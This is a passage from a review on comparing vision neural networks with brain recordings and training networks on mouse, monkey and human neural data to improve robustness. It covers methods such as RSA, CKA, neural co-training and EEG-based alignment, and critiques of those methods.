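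Flexible fitting is one reason that different networks score alike. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether it can identify the right network when the right answer is known. They used 4.5 million human judgments of which of three pictured objects is the odd one out. The procedure was as follows:

1. They transformed each of 20 networks' representations with fitted weights, so that the distances between objects predicted people's choices as well as possible.
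2. They used one transformed network to generate artificial choices, adding enough randomness to match the disagreement between people.
3. They fitted all 20 original networks to the artificial choices and checked whether the network that had generated them predicted new ones best.

Even with millions of artificial choices, the comparison picked the right network less than 80% of the time. The errors were systematic, with some networks picked too often and others too rarely. Avitan and Golan attribute them mainly to how the fitted weights changed the networks' geometry and to differences in how many dimensions the transformed representations effectively used.

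A success rate near 80% is far better than the 5% expected from guessing among 20 networks, so the fitted scores contain information about which network is right. The simulations concern behaviour, and brain recordings could give better or worse results. Real comparisons are also harder because none of the candidate networks is the brain. The problem applies least to RSA without fitted weights, where the earlier simulations with AlexNet rarely selected the wrong layer. Avitan and Golan themselves think a high score is unlikely to arise by chance when researchers do no fitting.

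Networks may also score alike because they have learned the same things. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* compared individual dimensions of networks' activity and found that those shared by many networks were also the most similar to human visual cortex. This would mean that equal scores reflect the shared dimensions, and that networks differ mostly in dimensions the brain lacks. Höfling and colleagues suggest that brains and networks may share general features suited to the statistics of natural images but use different methods for the tasks themselves.

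Several researchers have proposed stricter standards. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, argue that a network's representations should match a brain's as closely as its behaviour does. In practice, this means a network should be as similar to a brain as another brain is. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) applies the same idea to fitting, by mapping a network onto a brain the way researchers map one animal's brain onto another's.

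Höfling and colleagues' own test uses the relations between brain areas. They compare V1 in one person with every visual area in another, which gives a list of scores that is high for V1 and its neighbours and lower elsewhere. These lists are very consistent across people and differ from area to area. A network layer that resembles V1 should produce a similar list. All 47 networks fell short of the agreement between people, and networks with tied scores for a single area often produced very different lists. The video-prediction networks, which had the best overall scores, failed the test for most areas.

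A more direct approach is to choose inputs on which networks disagree. In *Controversial stimuli* (2020), Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte searched for images that two networks confidently assigned to different categories. A photograph of a cat cannot separate two networks that both label it "cat", but people's answers to an image the networks disagree on are evidence against at least one of them. The researchers did this with handwritten digits and small photographs. The networks that best predicted people's answers had learned what images in each category look like, as well as how to label them, but no network fully explained the answers.

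Kriegeskorte helped develop RSA, so his involvement in the 2020 study also shows that supporters and sceptics of the method can agree on controversial images as a remedy. These images separate features that tend to occur together in ordinary photographs, and they distinguish networks that would otherwise score the same. The study tested behaviour, so it does not by itself show which network's geometry is more brain-like.

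### Simple features that dominate the geometry

RSA treats large distances as important, but a network may rely just as much on small ones. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training networks to report several features of their inputs and making sure the networks learned all of them equally well. Features that were simpler to compute or learned first still accounted for more of the variation in activity.

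An invented example shows how this affects RSA. Four pictures each show two shapes. The shapes are either both red or both blue, which is a simple feature, and they either match or differ in shape, which is a more complex one. Each combination of colour and matching occurs once. In network A, changing the colour moves the activity pattern by 4, and changing whether the shapes match moves it by 1 in a perpendicular direction. The table compares A's Euclidean RDM with those of three other networks.

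| Network compared with A | Colour moves activity by | Matching moves activity by | Pearson's correlation with A's RDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 | 0 | 0.999 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0.53 |
| D | 0 | 4 | −0.47 |

Networks A and C represent the same two features, and network B cannot tell whether the shapes match. Yet RSA finds A much more similar to B than to C. A brain that computes both features could likewise appear to match a network that computes only the simple one.

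The bias also limits RSA as a tool for interpreting networks. A researcher who compared A's RDM with a hand-made RDM for each feature would conclude that A represents colour and little else. Yet a decoder trained to detect matching would do so perfectly, because a network's activations contain no noise and a later layer can multiply a small difference by a large weight. In a brain, noise would make a very small difference harder for later neurons to detect, so the size of a distance is a better guide to how useful the difference is. Crossnobis distances rely on this, and they have no equivalent for an ordinary network.

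Another answer is to choose the comparison based on what the system needs to do. *Constructing Representational Similarity Metrics* (Harvey, 2025) shows that CKA is an average over many imaginary decoding tasks. Each task involves finding suitable weighted sums of the network's and the brain's activity and checking whether their outputs agree. Standard CKA weights every possible task equally. A researcher can give more weight to an important task, such as matching shapes, but has to know before the analysis that it is important.

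Kamitani (2026), in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, tests features one at a time by checking whether a brain and a network respond to the same change in corresponding ways. Suppose the change is from an inanimate object to an animal. Kamitani estimates how the change alters brain activity, translates the result into network activity using fitted weights, and compares it with a direct estimate of how the change alters network activity. The two estimates should match if the brain and network share the transformation. Kamitani measures the discrepancy in both directions and divides it by the discrepancy for randomly mismatched pairs, so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means chance-level agreement.

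In a simulation, the "brain" represented five properties of an object: horizontal position, vertical position, size, orientation and colour. One network represented only the two positions, and another represented only the other three properties. Their RSA scores were 0.57 and 0.72, which do not show which properties each network lacks. The highest canonical correlation with the brain was 0.99 for both. In Kamitani's test, each network scored about 0.02 for the properties it had and about 0.57 for those it lacked.

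Kamitani then applied the test to fMRI from five people and to three image-recognition networks. The change between inanimate and animate had the lowest discrepancy, at 0.39, and the next lowest was 0.52. For meaningful properties such as animacy, agreement was best between later brain areas and deeper layers, while for simple visual properties it was best between early areas and shallow layers. This is some evidence that the brain and the networks share particular distinctions as well as an overall geometry.

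However, the scores are hard to interpret. In the simulation, a network that shared nothing with the brain scored about 0.58 instead of 1, so 0.52 may represent little agreement, although the baseline could be different for real recordings. The test also uses other AI models to define each change, so it can only find transformations those models capture. The strongest result is for animacy, the distinction that even a very crude model of IT gets right, so it does not show whether networks share the brain's finer distinctions.

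## Animal recordings as a teacher for vision networks

Researchers can use a similarity measure to train a network as well as to test one. *Representational Distance Learning for Deep Neural Networks* (McClure and Kriegeskorte, 2016) proposed training a "student" network to reproduce the RDMs of a "teacher", such as another network. Training uses gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks, which calculates how a slight change to each connection strength would alter the error and then adjusts all the strengths to reduce it. Here the error is the difference between the student's and teacher's RDMs. If the teacher's patterns for two images are far apart and the student's are close together, training pushes the student's patterns apart.

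Because the size of an RDM doesn't depend on the number of units, the student and teacher can have different architectures, and the teacher doesn't have to be artificial. McClure and Kriegeskorte suggested that a biological brain could be the teacher, and Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) tried this with recordings from mice in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*. Other researchers have since used recordings from monkeys and people. This training is a form of neural regularisation, which adds a term to a network's training loss to penalise departure from recorded brain representations.

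### Why recordings might help

The neuroscientists Andreas Tolias, Fabian Sinz and James DiCarlo have led much of this work. They start from the observation that people barely notice some distortions that ruin a network's accuracy, such as a little random noise or an adversarial perturbation. More training on clean photographs does not reliably solve the problem. Many ways of classifying the photographs fit the labels equally well, and training often produces one that depends on patterns a small distortion destroys.

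Something other than the labels therefore has to steer the network towards a better solution. Researchers call a tendency to favour some solutions over others an inductive bias. Animals must recognise things in constantly changing conditions, so their visual systems presumably have useful biases, but nobody understands the brain's wiring well enough to build them into a network by hand. Researchers hope that recorded neural responses reflect these biases, and that a network can acquire them by learning to represent images as the brain does.

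In 2019, Sinz, Tolias and colleagues turned this into a prediction, the neural co-training hypothesis. *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (Safarani, Nix and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the idea that a network will handle unfamiliar kinds of images better if it learns to classify images and predict neural responses at the same time. DiCarlo also suspected that brain-like features could improve computer vision, according to MIT News. His group had found a hint of this in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020), where networks with a layer that matched primate V1 better were harder to fool with adversarial perturbations.

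That correlation does not show that resembling V1 makes a network robust, and it may not hold widely. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found only a weak overall correlation between human-likeness and adversarial robustness across more than 100 networks. Training on recordings is a more direct test, because researchers change how brain-like a network is and check whether its robustness changes. The experiments so far are early and use small image classifiers, some of which classified fewer than half of the undistorted test images correctly.

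### Cleaning up recordings from mice

Li and colleagues chose mice because genetic tools let researchers record about 8,000 mouse neurons at once with two-photon imaging. The mice were awake, with their heads held still, and could run on a treadmill while greyscale photographs from ImageNet appeared for half a second each. Each experiment used 5,100 photographs. To fit in as many as possible, the researchers showed 5,000 once and the other 100 ten times each.

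The repeated photographs showed how reliable each neuron was. The researchers multiplied each neuron's responses by σ/η, where σ² is the variance of its average response across images and η² is the average variance of its responses to the same image. A neuron that responds differently each time the same photograph appears therefore counts for little. They then subtracted each neuron's average across images, rescaled each activity pattern to length 1, and computed the similarity between images *i* and *j* as

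*S*ᵢⱼ = **e**ᵢ · **e**ⱼ

where **e**ᵢ is the rescaled pattern for image *i*. The similarity is 1 if the two patterns point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so an RDM of 1 − *S* would contain the same information. Subtracting the averages removes the shared profile that gave the untrained network its lead in Leutenegger's study of V1.

Similarities based on single presentations were very noisy. For the 100 repeated photographs, they correlated at only 0.39 with the similarities averaged over all the repeats. Averaging wasn't possible for the other 5,000 photographs, so the researchers trained a small network with three convolutional layers to predict each neuron's response from the photograph. The network also received the mouse's pupil size, eye position and running speed, because these also affect activity in V1.

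Random noise differs from one presentation to the next, so a model cannot predict it from the photograph. If the model learns from thousands of responses without overfitting, its predictions will mostly reflect the photograph's effect. Li and colleagues recomputed the similarities from the predicted responses, giving more weight to neurons that the model predicted well. This raised the correlation with the averages over repeats to 0.73. The structure of these averages was also stable across mice and days, so they combined eight recording sessions into one table of similarities for the roughly 12.5 million pairs of the 5,000 photographs.

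Denoising also discards whatever the predictive model failed to learn about how the neurons respond to the photographs. The teacher is therefore a simplified model of mouse V1.

### The similarity loss

The student was ResNet18, an image-recognition network with 18 layers. It had to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, converted to greyscale, and also to reproduce the similarities from the mice. For a pair of photographs *i* and *j* that the mice had seen, the loss was

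*L* = *L*_task + α [ arctanh(*S*ᵢⱼ^network) − arctanh(*S*ᵢⱼ^mouse) ]²

where *L*_task is the usual penalty for wrong labels and α sets how much the mouse data count. The function arctanh stretches the scale near −1 and 1. As a result, a network that gives a pair of photographs a similarity of 0.9 when the mouse value is 0.8 gets about 14 times the penalty of one that gives 0.1 when the mouse value is 0.

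It was not obvious which layer should resemble V1, so Li and colleagues allowed the training to decide. They took five layers spread through the network, computed the similarity *S*ᵢⱼ^(*k*) in each, and combined the results:

*S*ᵢⱼ^network = Σₖ γₖ *S*ᵢⱼ^(*k*), with γₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ γₖ = 1

The weights γₖ began at 0.2 each and changed during training along with the connection strengths. One weight usually rose to nearly 1 while the others fell to nearly 0. The layer with the largest weight was most often layer 5, although in some runs it was layer 1 or layer 9. The loss therefore made one fairly early layer mouse-like and did not directly constrain the later ones.

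Training alternated between batches of labeled CIFAR-10 photographs, for which there was no mouse data, and pairs of the photographs that the mice had seen, which had no labels in this task. This roughly doubled the training time, to about four and a half hours on one graphics processor.

Li and colleagues trained the network to match similarities rather than to predict each neuron's responses through fitted weights. They argue that matching similarities constrains the network more tightly, because fitted weights can undo changes such as the tenfold stretch in the earlier example. A network trained to predict responses could therefore learn to predict V1 accurately without adopting V1's geometry.

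### Results with mouse recordings

The researchers tested the network on CIFAR-10 photographs with random noise added to the pixels. At the highest noise level, the network was right about 50% of the time with mouse training and about 20% without it. Guessing would give 10%. The mouse training slightly reduced accuracy on clean photographs. Robustness to noise increased steadily as the researchers raised α. A larger network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, also benefited from mouse training.

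Two other targets also improved robustness to noise, but less than the mouse similarities did. One was a shuffled version of those similarities, and the other came from a layer of the image-recognition network VGG-19 that earlier work had found to resemble V1. A third target, the similarities computed directly from the recordings without the predictive model, produced no comparable gain.

Li and colleagues also searched for the smallest adversarial perturbation that would make each network misclassify a photograph, and took the median over 1,000 photographs. The table gives this median both as the largest change to any pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and as the overall size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. Higher numbers mean that a network is harder to fool.

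| Target for the similarity loss | Largest change to a pixel | Overall size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| VGG-19 layer | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Mouse similarities | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The mouse similarities gave the best result on both measures, but the improvement was small in absolute terms. Ordinary image files store 256 levels of brightness, so neighbouring levels differ by 1/255, or about 0.0039. Even the most robust network in the table typically failed when every pixel changed by less than one level. An adversarially trained network that Li and colleagues cite for comparison withstood changes of 0.029, more than eight times as large as those that made the most robust network in the table fail. They point out that adversarial training prepares a network for one kind of perturbation and can leave it vulnerable to others,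 whereas the mouse training was not aimed at perturbations. In further tests, the mouse-trained network did better on three of four measures of perturbation size.

The shuffled similarities produced about half the gain of the real ones on these two measures. Some of the benefit therefore comes from giving the network any second target of this kind, rather than from what the mouse brain represents. The rest depends on matching the similarities to the right images, since it disappears when they are shuffled.

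Li and colleagues attribute the failure of the raw recordings to noise, which is plausible given the correlation of 0.39. But the predictive model may also have improved robustness itself. A small, heavily regularised convolutional network tends to respond smoothly to images, and a student that copies it might become more robust regardless of what the mice contributed. Training the same model on something other than mouse responses and using it as the teacher would test this, but the paper reports no such control. Li and colleagues say they don't know which aspects of the mouse representation help, and later researchers asked whether similarities between the pixels of the photographs would help as much.

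### Predicting responses in monkey V1

Safarani and colleagues used monkeys, whose vision is much closer to ours, and trained a network to predict the responses of the monkeys' neurons, the option that Li and colleagues had rejected. They recorded 458 neurons in V1 of two macaques over 32 sessions. The monkeys looked at a fixed point while about 24,000 greyscale photographs appeared for 120 milliseconds each, and the researchers counted each neuron's spikes from 40 to 160 milliseconds after a photograph appeared.

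The researchers first trained a predictive model on the recordings and used it to generate responses to all 100,000 photographs in Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 categories. They then trained VGG-19 to name each photograph's category and predict the generated responses to it. Both tasks used the same early layers, up to conv-3-1, where the network split into two branches. One branch continued through the later layers to a label, and the other led straight to the predicted spike counts. The early layers therefore had to develop features that served both tasks.

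The balance between the tasks matters, because a network that concentrates on one will neglect the other. Safarani and colleagues made the balance part of the training by minimising

*L*_class / σ_c² + *L*_neural / 2σ_n² + log σ_c + log σ_n

where *L*_class is the classification error, *L*_neural is the squared error in the predicted responses, and σ_c and σ_n are learned. A larger σ reduces the weight of its task, and the logarithms prevent the network from making both weights vanish.

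The researchers first checked whether a network can learn robustness from neural responses at all, using a teacher they knew to be robust. They trained a network on distorted photographs so that its early layers learned to ignore the distortions, and used it to generate V1-like responses to clean photographs. They then trained a new network on these responses, using only clean photographs, and it became almost as robust as its teacher in most tests. A teacher's responses to clean pictures can therefore carry information about how to handle distorted ones. This experiment did not test whether the responses of real neurons carry such information too.

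For the main test, the researchers distorted the test photographs in 14 ways, each at five levels of severity. They divided each network's accuracy on each distortion by the accuracy of a network trained only to classify, then averaged the ratios.

| Training | Accuracy on clean photographs | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 49.3% | 100% |
| With recorded V1 responses | not reported | 109% |
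| With predicted V1 responses | 46.3% | 118% |
| With shuffled predicted responses | 44.7% | 98% |

Training on the predicted responses improved accuracy on 9 of the 14 distortions, all of them noise, blur or digital effects such as compression. It did not improve accuracy on weather effects such as fog. Since the score is a ratio, 118% can correspond to a small difference in accuracy. If the ordinary network gets 20% of the blurred photographs right, a network that scores 118% gets 23.6% right. The training also lowered accuracy on clean photographs by three percentage points, so it would help only users who expect many distorted pictures.

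The shuffled responses gave no benefit here, although the shuffled similarities did in the mouse study, so this result is better evidence that the content of the recordings matters. The raw recordings also did better than in the mouse study, producing half the gain of the predicted responses. Safarani and colleagues suggest that the predicted responses worked better because they were free of noise and covered the same 100,000 photographs as the classification task, whereas the monkeys had seen about 24,000 others.

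The researchers also varied the proportion of neural training in 60 networks. Networks that predicted V1 better tended to be more robust, even after allowing for differences in clean accuracy. This relation was far weaker with shuffled responses.

### What the monkey-trained network became sensitive to

To find out what their network had learned, Safarani and colleagues recorded the activity that a noisy photograph evoked in layer conv-3-1, then searched for a new picture that evoked nearly the same activity with limited contrast. Because of this limit, the contrast in the new picture has to be concentrated on whatever affects the layer most.

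The mathematics is simple if the change in the layer's activity is approximated by a quadratic function. Let λ be the layer's sensitivity to one particular pattern of light and dark in the picture. The reconstruction then keeps a fraction

λ / (λ + γ)

of that pattern's original contrast, where γ increases as the contrast limit gets tighter. When γ is 1, a pattern with a sensitivity of 9 keeps 90% of its contrast and one with a sensitivity of 0.1 keeps only 9%.

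Reconstructions from the ordinary network contained much of the background noise, while those from the monkey-trained network had less noise and stronger edges around objects. Reduced sensitivity to fine detail, where much of the noise is, explains at most part of this difference. When the researchers adjusted the original noisy photographs to have the same mixture of coarse and fine detail as the reconstructions, the photographs still had more background noise and weaker edges.

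On 70 photographs without added noise, the monkey-trained network's reconstructions also put more contrast into the regions where a model of eye movements predicted people would look. This fits a theory that V1 helps direct attention to conspicuous parts of a scene. Safarani and colleagues stress that the finding is a correlation. The network trained on distorted photographs was robust without this emphasis, so robustness does not require it.

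### Similar gains from random data

Two other studies of V1, both described in *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026), cast doubt on the role of the recordings. In 2020, Federer, Xu and colleagues trained a small network called CORnet-Z to classify CIFAR-100 photographs while matching recordings from macaque V1. The network became more accurate and was less affected by wrong labels in its training data. It improved by a similar amount when the researchers shuffled the recordings across images or replaced them with random numbers that had similar statistics.

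The recordings helped only when Federer and colleagues used them to train the network's early layers. Training the middle or late layers to match V1 made the network perform worse than an ordinary one. This fits the usual correspondence between early layers and V1, but it could also mean that late layers have less spare capacity for a second task.

In 2022, Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues repeated the approach with deep canonical correlation, which uses small extra networks to transform the brain data and the student's activity before applying canonical correlation. They reported larger gains, but according to Jain and colleagues, noise with similar statistics again did about as well as the recordings.

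These results do not directly contradict Safarani and colleagues, who measured robustness to distorted images and used a predictive model to denoise the neural responses. If the V1 recordings in the other studies were too noisy to carry much information beyond their overall statistics, random numbers with the same statistics would train a network nearly as well. Jain and colleagues suspect something similar. V1 neurons respond to small details at particular positions, so even a slight eye movement changes which details they respond to.

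### Recordings from monkey IT

DiCarlo's group instead used IT cortex, where responses depend less on an object's exact position. Majaj and colleagues had shown that these responses predict human performance. *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (Dapello, Kar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a network with more IT-like late layers would also behave more like a person.

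The researchers recorded neural activity with electrode arrays in the IT cortex of six macaques. They started with CORnet-S, a deeper relative of CORnet-Z that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. They then trained all its layers further, with a loss designed to raise the CKA score between its late layer and IT while preserving its accuracy at recognising objects. The comparison used no fitted weights to map the network's responses onto the brain's, so training had to change the network's own geometry.

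CKA is a risky training target because, as Cloos and colleagues found, a network can score highly even when it is missing information. To guard against this, Dapello and colleagues measured each network's similarity to IT in monkeys whose recordings they had not used in training, so a network couldn't score well by fitting the peculiarities of a few electrodes. They also tested the networks' behaviour, which the CKA term does not directly reward.

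The researchers trained many networks under different conditions. Networks that were more similar to IT in the new monkeys agreed more closely with people about which images were hard, and were more robust to adversarial perturbations. Both improvements carried over to a set of images with different statistics from the training images. This is the best evidence among the animal studies that neural training makes a network's errors more human-like, since the mouse and V1 studies tested only accuracy. However, the different training conditions could also have affected behaviour in ways unrelated to IT similarity.

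The adversarial test was also very mild. Dapello and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by at most 1/1020 of the range from black to white, a quarter of the difference between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Rounding the image to the nearest level could erase such a perturbation. The adversarially trained network cited in the mouse study withstood changes about 30 times as large, although on different photographs. An improvement on the IT study's test shows that training made the network somewhat less sensitive, but not that it would resist a serious attack.

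Neither improvement extended to kinds of object missing from the IT training images. This is a problem for the general form of the hypothesis, because a network that had learned the brain's overall way of dealing with distortion should have been able to use it on any object. The recordings seem more likely to have supplied extra, detailed information about particular categories. Gains from V1 did extend to photographs the animals had never seen, perhaps because V1 responds to edges and textures that occur in almost every picture. Dapello and colleagues call for larger sets of recordings, and recordings of many more categories would show how much of the limit is due to the data.

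### Training on V1, V4 and IT together

Jain and colleagues expected that matching several brain areas at once would help more than matching one. They trained CORnet-Z to classify CIFAR-100 photographs while also training three of its layers to match recordings from macaque V1, V4 and IT. The data were modest, covering the responses of 166 V1 neurons to 7,250 images and of 88 V4 sites and 168 IT sites to 3,200 images. They used the recordings directly, without a predictive model. They trained each network from ten random starting points and tested it on 19 kinds of distortion.

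With deep canonical correlation, the method that had worked well for Pirlot and colleagues, matching V1, V4 and IT together produced no significant improvement on any distortion, and neither did matching V1 or V4 alone. Matching IT alone helped with two distortions, JPEG compression and pixelation.

The researchers then tried two other ways of matching the network to all three areas. InfoNCE rewards the network for making its pattern for an image more similar to the brain's pattern for that image than to the brain's patterns for other images. VICReg makes the two patterns for each image more similar, and also stops the network from giving every image the same pattern or encoding the same information repeatedly. VICReg significantly improved accuracy on 4 of the 19 distortions: contrast, saturation, fog and frost. According to the paper's abstract, InfoNCE did so on 2, but the detailed results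 list only contrast.

These gains differ from those of Safarani and colleagues, who found improvements for noise and blur but not for weather. If recordings gave networks one general kind of robustness, the gains should overlap more. But the studies used different networks, photographs, recordings and losses, so it is hard to say which of these explains the mismatch.

The experiment also doesn't show that three areas are better than one. Jain and colleagues compared single areas with the combination only under deep canonical correlation, where the combination had no significant benefit. They used VICReg, the loss that worked best, only on all three areas together.

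Shuffling the recordings made the network trained with deep canonical correlation much less robust. But the network trained on real recordings had not beaten the ordinary one, so this mainly shows that shuffled recordings do harm. The VICReg result is more favourable to the hypothesis, because networks trained on real recordings did better than those trained on shuffled ones on nine distortions, including three of the four on which VICReg had beaten the ordinary network. Shuffling made no difference with InfoNCE.

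All three methods pass the student network's activity and the recordings through small extra networks before comparing them. Li and colleagues' argument against fitted weights applies even more strongly here, because the extra networks can learn to correct for much of the mismatch and leave the student's own geometry largely unchanged. This could be one reason for the weak results. Jain and colleagues point to the small amount of data, and suggest generating more with a predictive model, as the mouse and monkey V1 studies did. Using the recordings also slowed training considerably, even with small networks. Each pass through the training data took about 77 seconds with three brain areas, compared with 14 seconds without any.

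### The robustness of the brain's own neurons

The case for learning robustness from recordings depends on the recorded neurons being robust themselves. Adversarial perturbations rarely fool people, but individual neurons could be less stable than people's behaviour. Guo, Lee and colleagues, including DiCarlo and Dapello, tested this in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022). They developed a way to search for small changes to a picture that would disrupt the responses of neurons in a monkey's visual system, and found that the neurons were about as easy to disrupt as the units of adversarially trained networks.

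Recordings can still be useful as a teacher. Li and colleagues' mouse-trained network was far less robust than an adversarially trained one, so a network could become much more robust before it matched monkey neurons. But if the neurons are no more robust than adversarially trained networks, copying each neuron's response would add little adversarial robustness beyond what adversarial training already provides. Later stages of the brain might still be more robust because they combine many unstable responses. A student network would then also have to learn how the brain combines them.

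There is also little sign that adversarial robustness and a brain-like representation go together. Qian and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks and found that they were no closer to the monkeys than ordinary networks were. They had also become much less similar to the ordinary networks. A network can evidently gain robustness by developing a representation unlike that of either the monkeys or ordinary networks.

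## Human recordings as a teacher for vision networks

Human brain recordings are the obvious data for training a network to process images as people do. Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, so they use fMRI and EEG, which are noisier and coarser. But with human data, they don't have to assume that what a network learns from a mouse or a monkey also holds for people. Several groups have published large sets of human recordings, so researchers can train a network on them without running a new experiment.

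EEG is probably a weaker signal than fMRI for teaching vision networks. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) compared both types of recording with vision and language networks. Two unrelated signals can look alike just because both change gradually, so the comparison used a baseline that accounts for this smoothness. The match exceeded the baseline by much more for fMRI than for EEG. Larger networks appeared to match the recordings better because of shared smoothness over time.

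### Weighting training examples by fMRI responses

Fong, Scheirer and Cox (2018), in *Using human brain activity to guide machine learning*, made an early attempt to use fMRI to decide how much each training picture should count. The recordings came from one person who had viewed 1,386 photographs of natural scenes. They trained classifiers to detect humans, animals, buildings or food.

Each classifier received a fixed description of a picture, either from AlexNet or from an older hand-designed method based on edge orientation. The recordings did not change this description. The classifier learned only where to draw the boundary between, for example, pictures with and without animals.

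To weight the pictures, the researchers first trained a separate classifier to tell from seven high-level visual areas whether the person was looking at an animal. This gave a probability *c* for each picture, which they used to scale the penalty for a mistake:

penalty = (1 + *c*) × max(0, 1 − *z*)

Here *z* is positive if the picture classifier is right and negative if it is wrong, and its size reflects the classifier's confidence. If the classifier misses an animal and *z* = −0.5, the usual penalty is 1.5. The penalty rises to 2.85 if the brain activity clearly indicated an animal (*c* = 0.9), but only to 1.65 if it did not (*c* = 0.1). Training therefore gives the most weight to pictures that the brain seemed to recognise easily. The trained classifier needs no brain data.

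The weighting significantly improved accuracy for all four categories. It helped more with the edge-based descriptions than with AlexNet's, perhaps because AlexNet's already contained some of the information the weighting added. As expected, weights from an area that responds to bodies helped with humans and animals, and weights from an area that responds to places helped with buildings and food.

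It is less clear that the brain's response to each individual picture mattered. Because *c* is the estimated probability that a picture belongs to the category, a brain area that recognises animals gives nearly all the animal pictures larger weights than the other pictures. Shuffling the weights among the animal pictures would show whether this general emphasis is enough. Fong and colleagues also describe the resulting decisions as more human-like, but they measured accuracy, not whether the classifiers made the same errors as people.

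### Slow drift that can pass for visual content

A dispute about EEG shows how a network can seem to learn from the brain when it has learned something else. In *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification* (2017), Spampinato, Palazzo and colleagues reported that they could tell from a person's EEG which category of ImageNet photograph the person was viewing. They then built an object classifier using features derived from the EEG. Later papers reported further successes, including generating pictures of what people were seeing.

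The original experiment used a block design, in which people saw all the photographs of one category together. EEG drifts over time for reasons unrelated to the pictures, such as drying electrode gel or growing tiredness. If an experiment shows a person 50 photographs of dogs and, a few minutes later, 50 of cars, the recordings for the two categories will differ because of the drift, even if the person's eyes are closed. When the test recordings come from the same blocks as the training recordings, a network can identify the category from signs of when a recording was made.

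Li, Johansen and colleagues repeated the work with the categories mixed in a rapid sequence (*The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*). The method failed, and they concluded that the original results depended on the block design.

*Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020) defends the original results. It argues that correlations in EEG last for seconds rather than minutes, and that rapid mixed sequences suppress the signals a classifier needs. Its main evidence is a test in which people saw pictures in random order and the researchers labelled each recording by its block rather than by the picture's content. The pictures in a block shared only their timing, so any accuracy above chance had to come from timing. Timing inflated accuracy by less than 10%, compared with about 50% in the critics' version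 of the test.

This reply shows that the size of the problem depends on the experiment, but there is still reason to mix the categories. A visual signal strong enough to be useful should survive in a well-designed mixed sequence. In *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues report that an earlier attempt with randomised pictures did not do significantly better than chance when it used as much data as the original experiments. They conclude that there are strong limits on how well anyone can classify objects from EEG.

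The confound matters even more when the recordings are used to train a network. If each category is shown in its own block, the drift acts as a category label, so a network trained to predict the EEG also learns to separate the categories. The network could improve as a result without learning anything about how the brain represents pictures. Shuffling the recordings across pictures would not reveal the problem, because it would remove the accidental labels along with any real information about the pictures. The experimenter has to prevent the problem when choosing the order of the pictures.

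### ReAlnet: training on one person's EEG

*Achieving more human brain-like vision via human EEG representational alignment* (Lu, Wang and Golomb, 2024) used EEG recordings of people viewing a rapid stream of photographs. Ten people had each seen 16,540 training photographs four times, for 100 milliseconds at a time. The researchers kept the signals from 17 electrodes towards the back of the head and took 20 measurements from each during the first 200 milliseconds. This gave 340 numbers per photograph, averaged over the four presentations.

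They trained a separate network, called a ReAlnet, for each person. All ten started as copies of the trained CORnet-S that the monkey IT study also started from. CORnet-S has four visual layers, named after V1, V2, V4 and IT. The researchers attached a small network to each layer to reduce its activity to 128 numbers, then predicted each of the 340 EEG values from a weighted sum of the resulting 512 numbers. Training can therefore adjust all four layers, and the researchers don't have to decide in advance which layer corresponds to which part of the brain's response.

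The training loss was

*L* = *L*_class + β(*L*_error + *L*_contrast)

where *L*_class is the classification error, *L*_error is the mean squared error in the predicted EEG, and β was 100 in the main experiment. The contrastive term simplifies to

*L*_contrast = 1 − *r*_same + *r*_different

Here *r*_same is the average correlation between the predicted and recorded EEG for the same photograph, and *r*_different is the average correlation between the predicted EEG for one photograph and the recorded EEG for another.

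The contrastive term is useful because almost any picture that suddenly appears evokes a similar wave in the EEG. A network could keep the squared error fairly low by predicting the average wave every time, but *r*_same and *r*_different would then be equal and the contrastive term would stay at 1. To reduce that term, the network's predictions have to distinguish one photograph from another. The shared wave is also a reason not to read much into the correlation of 0.78 between the predicted and recorded EEG for test photographs.

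### How much more brain-like the ReAlnets became

The researchers then compared each layer's RDM with EEG recordings for 200 new photographs. They measured the EEG distance between two photographs by how accurately a linear decoder could tell them apart at each moment. They did not use the extra networks for this comparison, so an improvement means the geometry of CORnet's own layers had changed.

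All ten ReAlnets matched their person's EEG better than the original CORnet did. At the peak of the match, the largest gain in correlation was 0.06, and the largest relative gain was 40%. If both figures describe the same layer, its correlation with the EEG rose from 0.15 to 0.21, so the variance it explained rose from about 2% to 4%. Noise in the EEG also limits the score. Lu and colleagues call the effects modest.

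The ReAlnets' improved similarity to the brain extended to new kinds of object, since none of the test photographs came from a category in the training set. This is encouraging because the improvements in behaviour and robustness in the monkey IT study did not extend to new kinds of object. But the two studies used different measures, and the ReAlnets had trained on 1,654 kinds of object, which may have helped as much as the source of the recordings.

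A ReAlnet matched the EEG of the person whose data it was trained on better than it matched other people's, but it still generally matched other people's EEG better than CORnet did.

A stronger test used fMRI recordings from three other people, who had viewed 50 natural photographs, 40 artificial shapes and 10 letters. The ReAlnets were generally more similar than CORnet to these recordings, although CORnet did better in a few comparisons. The improvement was clearest in V2 and V4 for photographs, and in V1 and V2 for shapes. ReAlnets that gained more similarity to EEG also tended to gain more similarity to fMRI (a correlation of 0.92 across the ten). A quirk of the EEG equipment would not easily explain this, because fMRI measures a different signal.

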